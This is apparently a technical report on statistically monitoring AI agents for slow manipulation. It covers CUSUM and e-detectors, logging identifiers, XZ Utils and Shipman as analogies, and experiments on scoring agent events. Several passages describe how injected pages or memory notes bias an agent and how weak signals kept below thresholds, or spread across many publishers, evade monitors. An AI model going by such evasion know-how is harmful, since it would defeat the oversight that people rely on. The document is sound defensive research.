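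Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, show how badly good results on the CERT data can mislead. They asked five security experts to rate the realism of its log entries, and the average was 1.78 out of 5. They then trained four detectors on the CERT data. On further CERT data, three of these caught 93% to 96% of attacks, and 88% to 93% of their alerts were correct. On logs from three other simulated organisations, the same three flagged everything, so they caught every attack but only 30% of their alerts were correct, which was the share of attacks in the test. The fourth did little better. An overseer should ask for results on the organisation's own logs before buying a detector that did well on the CERT data.

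### Years of trust in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered that recent versions contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The backdoor came from an account under the name Jia Tan.

The preparation took more than two years. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates its start to late 2021, and CyberScoop reports that Jia Tan sent a first "fix" to the project's mailing list that October. In 2022 two unfamiliar names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan behaved well under review and eventually earned the role of co-maintainer, which, as The Intercept (2024) notes, allowed the account to add code without anyone's approval.

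Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes a report that the account's first known contribution, in 2021, was to another project, libarchive, where it replaced a function with a less secure one. Nobody noticed this early warning at the time. Even if somebody had, a reviewer at XZ Utils would have needed to look up the account's work elsewhere to learn of it.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes finding the backdoor by accident, after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund found it before most Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. The backdoor might have spread much further if its code had run faster.

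Linking the previously unknown names that supported the same request would have justified a closer look but little more, because new and impatient users turn up in many honest projects. Comparing each packaged release with the source code that people could review would have been more reliable. Freund found that one part of the backdoor was present only in the packaged releases, so this check would have revealed the extra line regardless of who had added it or how long they had been trusted.

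Links between events are also useful after something harmful is discovered. On the day Freund published his findings, Delalande (2024) replied, hoping that recent changes to Linux itself involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. An overseer who finds one harmful document should likewise be able to list every action and memory entry that came after an agent read it. This takes minutes if the log has the right identifiers but may be impossible without them.

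### Who counts as one agent

An overseer can record far more about an AI agent than an employer can about an employee, including every page it reads and every instruction it receives. But it's harder to decide what counts as one agent. A company may run the supplier assistant from the earlier example as 20 copies with the same instructions. A profile of "the assistant" could cover one copy or all 20, and the choice greatly affects detection.

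Suppose each copy makes ten recommendations a week, and a web page shifts recommendations towards supplier A by a quarter of a standard deviation. A 50% chance of detecting the shift requires 144 affected recommendations, by the window formula given earlier (n = 9/δ²).

| Copies the page affects | What the overseer adds up | Average shift | Recommendations needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Each copy separately | 0.25 | 144 | 14.4 |
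| All 20 | All copies together | 0.25 | 144 | 0.7 |
| One | That copy alone | 0.25 | 144 | 14.4 |
| One | All copies together | 0.0125 | 57,600 | 288 |

Adding up all the copies is 20 times as fast if the page has reached every one of them, and 20 times as slow if it has reached only one. The overseer doesn't know in advance which is true, so it makes sense to keep both totals, plus a third for all recommendations that followed a reading of the page. (The gain from combining copies will be smaller in practice, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and their scores are not fully independent.)

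Copies of an agent are better suited to peer comparison than human employees such as accountants, who differ in experience and clients. The copies can have the same model, instructions and task, and differ only in what they have read. But if they all share one memory store, a harmful entry changes all of them at once, and comparing them won't reveal it. The overseer should keep at least one copy that doesn't use the shared memory.

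Comparing an agent with its own past can mislead when its model changes. Yu and colleagues generated their artificial logs by having AI agents play the staff of a company, and ran the simulation on three models with identical prompts. Staff running on GPT-4o communicated about eight times as much as those on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those on DeepSeek V3 worked until 22:47 on average, about three hours later than the others, apparently because they kept polishing documents. Behaviour analytics would treat a switch between these models as a dramatic change in every employee. The models are old now, but any update may have a similar effect, so the overseer needs a separate profile for each version. Totals of money sent to a recipient should carry over between versions, since otherwise a manipulator's total would reset to zero with every update.

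Delegation also hides the source of an event. Managers in the CERT study mostly involved their subordinates in a fraud without the subordinates' knowledge. Similarly, when one agent asks a second agent to make a payment, the log shows the payment under the second agent, which was only following instructions. To make the payment traceable to its source, the log has to record who began the task.

### What the log needs to record

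For each event, the log should contain the time and the following identifiers.

| Identifier | What it allows the overseer to link |
|---|---|
| Deployment, and the copy within it | Actions divided among several copies |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | A change in behaviour and the update that preceded it |
| Task, and the task that started it | Delegated work and whoever began it |
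| Person or program making the request | Requests from one user to several agents |
| Fingerprint of each text read, and its publisher | Actions that one document or publisher may have influenced |
| Memory entries read or written | An action today and a note from months ago |
| Final recipient of money or data | Transfers that reach one party by different routes |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the exact text. A web address is not enough, because the page can change after the agent reads it. The log also has to show where each memory entry came from, which is part of checking the memory itself.

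The agent must not be able to edit this log. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the recording software runs outside the agents' control and can add entries but not alter them. An overseer can use the same arrangement. Logs this detailed will contain customers' data, so they need protection too.

Even a complete log shows only what an agent read before it acted, which may not be what influenced it. Suppose 40 of 100 comparisons favour A more than expected, and the agent had read a certain page before 30 of those 40 but before only 6 of the other 60. The page may have swayed the agent, or the agent may look up pages about A whenever A is already a strong candidate. The overseer can find out by rerunning those 36 comparisons without the page, several times each because the agent's answers vary. An employer can't rerun an employee's decisions in this way. Rerunning comparisons is most useful for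 checking a few suspect pages, since among thousands of pages some will match the unexpected results by chance.

A careful manipulator won't rely on one page. A vendor could publish under a dozen names, much as the card fraudsters hid behind more than 100 fake merchants, and each page would have a small total. The overseer may never establish that the dozen publishers are the same company. But the pages all have to favour A to help the vendor, just as the strangers on the XZ mailing list all wanted Collin to accept help. So the overseer should also keep a total for each party that benefits, which doesn't require guessing who wrote what. That total will also rise if A becomes a better supplier, so someone will have to compare A's prices and service with its rivals' to tell the difference.

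## Adding up weak evidence: cumulative sums and alarm limits

A total kept for the right source still rises and falls by chance, so the overseer needs a rule for when a rise is too large to ignore. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection. Scores follow one pattern until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms.

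### From single readings to a running total

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the subject to Walter Shewhart, who plotted each measurement from a factory production line on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside fixed limits. The per-event threshold of 3 in the earlier calculations is a Shewhart chart. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead of judging each measurement alone. Both men wanted a method that was simple to use. The proofs that Page's rule was also the best of its kind came decades later.

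Page's rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here Gₜ is the total after event t, starting from 0, and xₜ is the evidence from that event. For the supplier assistant, xₜ is the score of its latest recommendation. The allowance k is subtracted from the total at every event, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit b.

Ordinary scores average 0, so subtracting the allowance k makes the total drift down when nothing is wrong. Only a lasting shift larger than k makes it climb steadily. The "max" keeps the total from going below zero, so an agent can't delay a later alarm by first behaving well and building up a negative total. Without this floor, and with an allowance of 0.5, 100 ordinary events would take the total to about −50. A shift of 1 would then add 0.5 per event, and the total would take another 100 events to get back to zero.

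The table shows ten scores, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4.8. The scores rise by about one standard deviation starting with the fifth event.

| Event | Score | Score minus allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
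| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 (alarm) |

No score comes near 3, so the per-event threshold never raises an alarm. The total was last at zero after event 4, so the best estimate is that the change began at event 5. A reviewer therefore gets six recommendations to read together instead of one that looks slightly generous. Detection in the table is a little faster than usual, because with these settings a shift of one standard deviation takes about ten events to detect on average.

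### Where the allowance comes from

The allowance follows from asking how much more likely a score is after the change than before it. Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the change moves their mean from 0 to m. The probability density at a score x is proportional to e^(−x²/2) before the change and to e^(−(x−m)²/2) after it. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, e^(mx − m²/2), and its logarithm is

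ℓ(x) = mx − m²/2 = m(x − m/2).

The log-likelihood ratio for an event is its score minus an allowance of m/2, all multiplied by m, where m is the size of the shift. For a shift of 0.5, the allowance is 0.25. A score of 1 is then 1.45 times as likely after the shift as before it, a score of 0.25 is equally likely either way, and a score of 0 is slightly more likely if nothing has changed. When events are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the right way to combine the logarithms is to add them.

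In the normal example, the log-likelihood ratio averages −m²/2 before the change and +m²/2 after it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CUSUM total equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting points. The rule therefore tests every possible start date at once while storing only one number.

Many of an agent's events have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether A won the comparison. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the corresponding score. If p is the expected chance of a bad outcome and the change multiplies its odds by R, then a bad outcome scores log[R/(1 − p + Rp)] and a good one scores log[1/(1 − p + Rp)]. Suppose R is 2 and a win for A counts as the bad outcome. In an ordinary comparison, where A has a 30% chance of winning, a win adds 0.43 and a loss subtracts 0.26. Where A is plainly the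 strongest candidate and has an 80% chance, a win adds only 0.11 and a loss subtracts 0.59. Adjusting p for each case lets an overseer combine easy and hard cases in one total.

### How long the alarm takes

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a version of the problem in which evidence flows in continuously. If h is the alarm limit for the summed log-likelihood ratios,

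false-alarm interval = (2/m²)(e^h − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/m²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

For the supplier assistant, m is 0.5, so 2/m² is 8. The per-event threshold of 3 gave one false alarm in 741 events, and for a fair comparison CUSUM should give the same. Solving 8(e^h − h − 1) = 741 gives h ≈ 4.6, and the delay is then

8(e^(−4.6) + 4.6 − 1) ≈ 29 events.

The per-event threshold took 161 recommendations to raise an alarm. At ten recommendations a week, the cumulative sum raises one after three weeks instead of sixteen, with no more false alarms. The accumulated shift by then is about 14 units instead of 80, which at $1,000 a unit is a loss of about $14,000 instead of $80,000.

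In the units of the scores, the limit is h/m, or about 9.2. Real scores arrive one at a time, so their running sum jumps past the limit instead of landing exactly on it, and a limit of 9.2 would give fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. A standard correction lowers the limit to about 8.0 and leaves the delay at about 29 events.

The formulas also assume a detector tuned to the true shift, which an overseer doesn't know. A wrong guess delays the alarm only modestly. If d is the true shift minus the allowance and b is the limit in score units, the average time to an alarm is (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1)/(2d²), or b² when d is zero. The table compares three detectors that each have a false-alarm interval of 741.

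| Lasting shift | Per-event threshold | CUSUM tuned to this shift | CUSUM tuned to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 536 | 207 | 265 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 75 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The per-event threshold takes 2 events to detect a shift of 3, and the CUSUM tuned to 0.5 takes just over 3. It makes sense to run both, since the threshold takes almost no effort to run. But their false alarms add up, so together they would give one about every 370 events unless the overseer raises both limits.

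All these delays are averages, and individual cases vary a lot. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated shift of 0.1 that a CUSUM with h = 2 detects after 60 events, although the formula gives an average of 227. When they lower the limit to 1, the same data trigger a false alarm at event 112. In a similar plot by Veeravalli and Banerjee, a related rule takes about 500 events to detect a shift of the same size.

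### In what sense CUSUM is best

To rank alarm rules, one has to decide what counts as delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case. The change may begin at any moment, and the scores before it may have left the detector in the least favourable state, such as a total of exactly zero. Among all rules with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, the best is the one with the shortest average delay in that worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls the result the first optimality proof of its kind. As γ grows, no rule can do better than a delay of about

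(log γ)/D,

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an event after the change, and CUSUM achieves this. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any false-alarm interval, and not just for very long ones. (Strictly, as Xie and colleagues note, the proof applies to a slightly modified version of the sum.)

For the supplier assistant, D is m²/2, or 0.125. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 53 events for an interval of 741. This is well above the 29 calculated earlier because the formula is accurate only for very long intervals. It is more useful for showing how the delay grows. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds (log 10)/0.125, or about 18 events, to the delay. With a per-event threshold, the same improvement would raise the delay from 161 events to about 1,200.

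This difference is largest for busy systems. The company with 200,000 agent events a day would need an average of 200,000 events between false alarms to cut them from 270 a day to one. At that setting, CUSUM would detect a shift of half a standard deviation after an average of 73 affected events, while a per-event threshold would need about 22,000.

The proofs assume that the overseer knows the distribution of scores before and after the change, that events are independent, and that the change lasts. Agents often break these assumptions. The distribution after the change is the harder one to know because the manipulator chooses it. A manipulator who tailors the size of the shift to the detector is harder to handle, and the overseer then needs a limit on losses as well as an alarm.

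*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual detection criteria may be unsuitable for brief changes when an alarm after the change has ended is as bad as no alarm. If the assistant favours A only in the ten comparisons that decide a large contract, the overseer should consider the probability of an alarm within those ten events rather than the average delay of 29 events.

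Lorden's worst case also assumes that nobody knows when a change might start. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) suggests that knowing more about when a change could start might allow faster detection than CUSUM. An overseer often does know more. If the assistant's model and instructions are fixed, its preferences can change only when it reads something new or rewrites its notes, and the log shows when it did either.

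### When the size of the shift is unknown

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) avoids choosing a shift. It is an average in which old scores gradually fade:

Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁.

If λ is 0.1, the latest score has a weight of 10%, and each earlier score has a tenth less weight than the one after it. Xie and colleagues describe the method as simple and say it needs no prior knowledge of the distributions. That is true of the calculation, but setting an alarm limit to give a chosen false-alarm interval still requires knowing how much ordinary scores vary.

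With λ at 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a limit of 0.6 would be reasonable. Under a lasting shift of 0.5, the average levels off at about 0.5 and crosses the limit only when random variation pushes it over. A CUSUM total keeps climbing for as long as the shift exceeds the allowance. A smaller λ makes the average steadier and allows a lower limit, but slows its response to large shifts.

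Another approach, the generalised likelihood ratio, takes each possible starting point and finds the shift that best explains the scores since then. If n normal scores add up to S, the best-fitting shift is their average, S/n, and the evidence for it is S²/(2n). The windows described earlier raised the alarm at a sum of 3√n, which gives evidence of 4.5 for any n (for example, 36 scores that add up to 18), so this method is like running windows of every length at once. It needs a higher limit because it has more chances to raise a false alarm. It also has to keep old scores, since the fitted value generally can't be updated from one number as CUSUM can. Limiting how far back it looks reduces the work.

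A mixture takes a weighted average of the evidence over many possible shifts instead of using the best fit. A cruder alternative is to run three CUSUMs, tuned to shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and investigate when any of them raises an alarm. To keep roughly 741 events between false alarms overall, each CUSUM needs to average about 2,200 events between its own false alarms. The overseer would then wait up to 37 events on average to detect a shift of 0.5, instead of 29. Because a wrong guess about the shift makes little difference in the table above, one CUSUM tuned to 0.5 and one per-event threshold would probably serve most overseers just as well.

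### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

The false-alarm intervals so far depend on normally distributed scores, but an agent's scores may be far from normal. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a family of rules whose false-alarm guarantee doesn't require a particular distribution and holds however often the overseer checks the scores.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose A has won at most 30% of comparisons in the accepted record. The overseer bets an imaginary dollar on A winning the next comparison. The stake becomes $1.70 if A wins and $0.70 if not. If A's chance of winning is 30%, the bet is fair, because 0.3 × 1.70 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 1. The overseer leaves the money in for the next comparison and also starts a new one-dollar bet each time.

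After n comparisons the overseer has put in n dollars. If nothing has changed, the bets together are worth no more than n dollars on average, and no rule for when to stop can improve on that. Suppose the alarm sounds when their total value reaches 741 dollars. The average number of comparisons before a false alarm must then be at least 741, because otherwise the overseer would profit on average from a fair game. If A begins winning eight comparisons in ten, a typical dollar grows by 42% at each comparison and reaches 741 dollars in about 19 comparisons.

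The guarantee also holds for the log-likelihood version of CUSUM if its limit is raised from 4.6 to log 741, or 6.6. This increases the delay in detecting a half-deviation shift from 29 to 45 events. If the scores are normal, the false-alarm interval is then about 5,900 events, which is more protection than the overseer needed. The longer delay is worth accepting when nobody has checked the shape of the distribution.

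The size of the bet matters in the same way as the allowance. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, explains that an average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so an overseer can average detectors that use small and large bets without losing the guarantee. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, its detectors reach the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare. One of them detects changes in a process that switches between two states, where the next event depends on the last.

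None of this protects against a wrong baseline. If an honest assistant would now choose A in 40% of comparisons because A has improved, the bet makes money on average, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Slow ramps and related events

A manipulator may increase the pressure gradually. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.01 at every event. With an allowance of 0.25, CUSUM doesn't tend to rise during the first 25 events, because the mean score hasn't yet exceeded the allowance. After that the excess grows with each event, and without random variation the total would reach the alarm limit of 9.2 at about event 68. Random variation usually makes the alarm sound somewhat earlier. With a per-event threshold of 3, the chance of an alarm doesn't reach 50% until about event 94.

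A ramp also makes the estimated start date too late, because the total tends to leave zero for the last time only after the shift has exceeded the allowance. In this example, the first few web pages that influenced the assistant might fall outside the period under review. A reviewer who suspects a ramp should look well before the estimated date.

Dependence between events is a more serious problem, because it makes false alarms much more frequent. The assistant's consecutive recommendations draw on the same notes, so one generous score is likely to follow another. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.3, which fades with distance. The variance of a long sum is then 1.86 times what it would be for independent scores, a ratio given by (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3). With that variance, the continuous-time formula gives a false-alarm interval of roughly 120 events, down from 741. Restoring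 the original interval means raising the limit from about 9 to about 15, which increases the detection delay from 29 events to about 45.

The standard remedy is to score each event against what the previous events predict. Xie and colleagues describe this generalised CUSUM, in which both likelihoods depend on past events, and report that under certain conditions it remains optimal when the interval between false alarms is very long. Xie recommends the same approach for streams of language-model interactions. It corrects the false-alarm rate, but in the example above it would still take about 45 events to raise an alarm, because related scores partly repeat the same evidence.

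For most overseers, a practical test is better than a formula. They can run the detector over a long stretch of accepted logs, in the original order, and count the alarms. Shuffling the events first would destroy the dependence between them and make the detector look far more reliable than it is.

### Harold Shipman's death records

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients, mostly older women, over more than two decades. A public inquiry counted 215 definite and 45 probable victims. After police arrested him in September 1998, statisticians asked whether a running total could have exposed him sooner.

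The data came from an official audit, *Harold Shipman's clinical practice 1974–1998* (Baker, 2001). Baker counted the death certificates that Shipman signed and compared them with those of other local doctors, adjusting for risk by comparing men and women and each age group separately. In 1985, for example, the other doctors had 626 female patients aged 75 or over and certified 10 deaths among them at home or on practice premises. At that rate, Shipman's 121 patients in the same group would have had 1.9 such deaths, but he certified 7.

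Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied an older relative of CUSUM to his patients aged 65 and over. It adds up log-likelihood ratios from a fixed starting date, without a floor at zero. To test for a doubled death rate, suppose the number of deaths in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If E is the expected number and O the observed number, doubling the rate makes the result 2^O × e^(−E) times as likely. The score for the year is therefore

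O × log 2 − E, or about 0.69 × O − E.

The table shows this score calculated from Baker's figures for women aged 65 and over who died at home or on practice premises. As in CUSUM, the running total cannot fall below zero.

| Year | Deaths certified | Deaths expected | Score | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 2 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1978 | 9 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1979 | 14 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
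| 1980 | 7 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| 1981 | 8 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| 1982 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 1983 | 2 | 3.8 | −2.4 | 8.2 |
| 1984 | 13 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| 1985 | 13 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 18.8 |

Spiegelhalter (2019), in *Learning from Data*, shows three alarm limits for error chances of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million, which correspond to totals of 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8. The figures above pass the loosest limit in 1979, the middle one in 1981 and the strictest in 1985. His slides date the alarm to 1985, "after only 40 deaths". That seems to mean excess deaths, since the table lists 73 deaths and about 32 were expected.

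Even so, the alarm would have come late. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe a woman Shipman killed in January 1986, just after the alarm would have sounded, who was the 65th of his 260 definite and probable victims. They also stress that early detection is only theoretical, because nobody had data on individual doctors' death rates at the time.

The date of the alarm depends heavily on the data. In the 2003 analysis it came in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the figures and the doctors or population used for comparison. In Baker's tables, the strictest alarm moves back to 1980 if the count includes the certificates Shipman signed for women of the same ages wherever they died, instead of only at home or on practice premises. The earlier date is not clearly an improvement. Few of the extra deaths in residential and nursing homes looked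 suspicious, so the alarm may have come early partly for the wrong reason.

A yearly threshold would have done worse during much of Shipman's career. Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman* puts his excess deaths in the early 1990s at around ten a year, which corresponds to a mean score of 1.7 standard deviations. A yearly threshold of 3 standard deviations would have had roughly a one in ten chance of raising an alarm each year.

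Researchers at Imperial College London tried a CUSUM on records for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. They widened the limits to allow for differences between patients that the records didn't capture. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 doctors still crossed the limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 300 alarms with innocent explanations.

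English hospitals have since used similar charts, and *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that one in five alerts could have been due to chance alone. The relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert. Part of such a fall would happen even if nobody acted, because an alarm tends to sound when chance has pushed the figures up. For the same reason, an overseer who deletes a suspicious note after an alarm and then sees the assistant's scores improve should be careful about attributing the improvement to the deletion.

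## Scoring agent behaviour so that there is something to add up

The detection delays calculated so far assume that manipulation changes the score. If it doesn't, the running total behaves exactly as it would without manipulation, and every alarm is false. The choice of score therefore matters at least as much as the rule for adding scores up.

### From text and tool calls to numbers

A tool call is fairly easy to turn into numbers because it has a name, arguments and often an amount or a recipient. Text is harder, and the crudest method is to search it for suspicious phrases and give each one a weight. A trained classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the text resembles known attacks. Many classifiers work on an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A language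 model can also fill in a form for each event, with fields such as "winning supplier" and "reason given", and a simple program can compute a score from it.

Most of these methods would miss the notes that led the supplier assistant towards A, because the notes contain no suspicious phrases and a classifier would probably rate them like any others. The earlier calculations scored how much more a recommendation favours A than the baseline predicts, and that score does rise. It makes sense to score recommendations because a vendor can make every page look harmless but gains nothing unless A wins more often. However, such a score responds only once the recommendations have begun to shift.

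Researchers usually report the quality of a score as its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The accuracy score in the test on real employees is the same measure.

If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and manipulation raises them by m, the difference between an affected score and an ordinary one has a mean of m and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is then Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can therefore convert the AUC for single events into the delays calculated earlier for a well-tuned CUSUM with one false alarm in 741 events.

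| Shift in standard deviations | AUC for single events | Average events until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 741 (all false) |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 207 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 3 |

A score with an AUC of 0.57 is almost useless for judging a single event, but it would detect a lasting change after about 75 events. Raising the AUC to 0.64 cuts that delay by more than half, while at exactly 0.50 more data doesn't help.

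### Testing accumulation on agents

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this on agents that attackers try to redirect through the text they read. The scoring stayed fixed throughout. Each event received the higher of two scores, one from a detector that used short runs of characters and one from a detector that compared the event's embedding with those of known attacks. The threshold for an alarm on a single event was 0.50. For each trajectory, Corll recorded the peak (the highest single score) and the persistence (the highest value reached by a CUSUM of the scores).

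The first test used 40 harmless trajectories and nine concentrated attacks, in which single events already tended to look suspicious. Scoring events one at a time gave an AUC of 0.766, and persistence gave 0.858. This gain of 0.092 is unlikely to be chance alone (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.155). But the peak, which adds nothing up, achieved two thirds of the gain, with an AUC of 0.828. The difference between persistence and the peak could easily be chance.

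Trajectory length may also explain some of the gain. The attack trajectories had at least 3.7 events on average and the harmless ones about two, so the attacks had more chances to produce a high score. If every event's score came from the same distribution, an attack of that length would still have a higher peak score than a harmless trajectory about 64% of the time.

The second test, which is closer to low-and-slow manipulation, used tasks in which an agent repeatedly copies, creates or uploads code repositories. Each attack trajectory had four weak signals added, all below the per-event threshold, and each control had four harmless additions. Because the trajectories chosen for attacks already tended to score higher before anything was added, Corll measured how much the additions raised each trajectory's persistence.

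In the four attack cases, persistence rose by 0.143, 0.051, 0.033 and 0.008. Comparing each of these with each of the six controls gives 24 pairs, and the attack had the larger rise in 17 of them, an AUC of 0.708. The same comparison for peaks gave an AUC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the effect came from accumulation rather than one unusually high event.

With only four attacks and six controls, a random ordering would do at least this well about 18% of the time. The scores of two controls also rose more than those of three of the four attacks. Corll presents the result as a demonstration that the mechanism can work, and it is too weak to support anything more.

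The method failed in the third test, which covered a broader range of actions, such as downloading and handling files. The AUC was 0.167, meaning that harmless additions usually raised persistence more than attacks did. All three attacks left it unchanged. The detector gave almost every action a score of about 0.42, and some harmless requests for information about a repository scored higher than harmful downloads. Corll tried allowances from 0.25 to 0.50, but the attack signals never accumulated more than the harmless additions.

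At one setting, an allowance of 0.25, the persistence of whole trajectories separated attacks from controls with an AUC of 0.889. But the separation came from differences in length and ordinary activity that existed before the additions, so an overseer using that setting would have been detecting long GitHub tasks.

### The narrow band of useful scores

A weak signal must score above the allowance to add to a CUSUM and below the threshold to escape single-event review. In Corll's tests, the allowance was between about 0.43 and 0.45 and the threshold was 0.50. With an allowance of 0.43, an event that scores 0.48 adds 0.05 to the total, and one that scores 0.42 subtracts 0.01. An event that scores 0.51 raises an alarm on its own.

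Two earlier runs show how much persistence's performance depends on the signals' scores. Its AUC was 0.463 when the signals scored between 0.41 and 0.46, against an allowance of 0.451, and 0.75 when they scored between 0.47 and 0.49. In the repository test, a quarter of the signals in the final attack cases scored between 0.46 and 0.50, but none did in the broader test.

A lasting rise of 0.05 would be obvious within a few events if harmless scores varied by only 0.01. It was hard to detect here because harmless scores overlapped with the raised ones. A detector that gave harmless events much lower scores would lower the allowance and widen the band, which helps an overseer more than adjusting the CUSUM does.

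Corll's allowance is also lower than the usual one. It is the median score of harmless events, so half of them score at or above it, and a long harmless task can build up a total by chance. Setting the allowance halfway between the average scores of harmless and affected events, as in the earlier derivation, would reduce that risk. If harmless events average 0.43 and weak signals average 0.48, the allowance becomes 0.455 and each signal adds only 0.025 on average.

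### Twelve runs of three tasks

Four attacks is a small sample, but only three of the repository tasks had enough suitable actions for running more. Corll could have run four different models on each of the three and reported twelve cases, but counting those cases separately would have been a mistake that ecologists call pseudo-replication. Runs of the same task share its instructions, its usual actions and the places where a signal can appear, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

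If m runs of each task have a correlation of ρ with one another, n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twelve runs, four per task and a correlation of 0.8, that is 12/3.4, or about 3.5. A confidence interval calculated from twelve cases would be much too narrow. Three tasks can't prove much even with perfect results. If all three scored above all six controls, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 84.

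The same problem affects the office-task experiment described earlier, in which Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 40 tasks about nine times each. They split the runs into training and test sets by category and outcome, but did not keep all the runs of a task in the same set. Most of the test runs were therefore probably repeats of tasks the monitor had trained on. Their 95% interval for the detection rate, 83% to 99%, also treats the runs as independent. Overseers testing a monitor should hold out whole tasks and report how many tasks they held out.

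### Adding up phrases, hidden states and surprise

Averaging scores over a conversation seems natural, but it can't expose persistence. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two turns or 200. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that the same holds for any weighted average and proposes another formula for programs that search messages for suspicious phrases. Leaving out some bonuses, it is

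conversation score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match,

and the program blocks the conversation at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 give 0.95, while a single match of 0.3 among four turns gives about 0.41.

The formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2%). The harmless conversations were mostly real, so the false-alarm rate is fairly convincing. The detection rate is much less convincing, because the attacks consisted mainly of sentences from the same categories of phrase that the program searches for. It caught none of the attacks in two other sets, which used innocent wording.

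It would also miss slow manipulation in long conversations, because it uses the share of turns with a match instead of the number of such turns. Four matches in 40 turns score only 0.5 + 0.045 = 0.545. Fraudsters exploited the same weakness to hide returned debits among sham ones. A CUSUM is less vulnerable because its total can't fall below zero.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations in which a user leads a chatbot step by step towards a harmful answer. A small network turns the chatbot's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, into a risk score r for each turn. The system converts r to log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a CUSUM. When the total is close to the limit, a second network simulates how the conversation might continue. The system raises the alarm early if hostile continuations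 would raise the total much more than harmless ones.

Log-odds are a sensible choice because they are closely related to the log-likelihood ratio, the ideal evidence for a CUSUM. If r is an accurate probability, its log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds, which are the odds of an attack in the training data. For example, if one training example in ten was an attack, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A score of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so the event is 2.25 times as likely under attack as otherwise, and it should add log 2.25, or 0.81, to the CUSUM rather than the raw 0.2.

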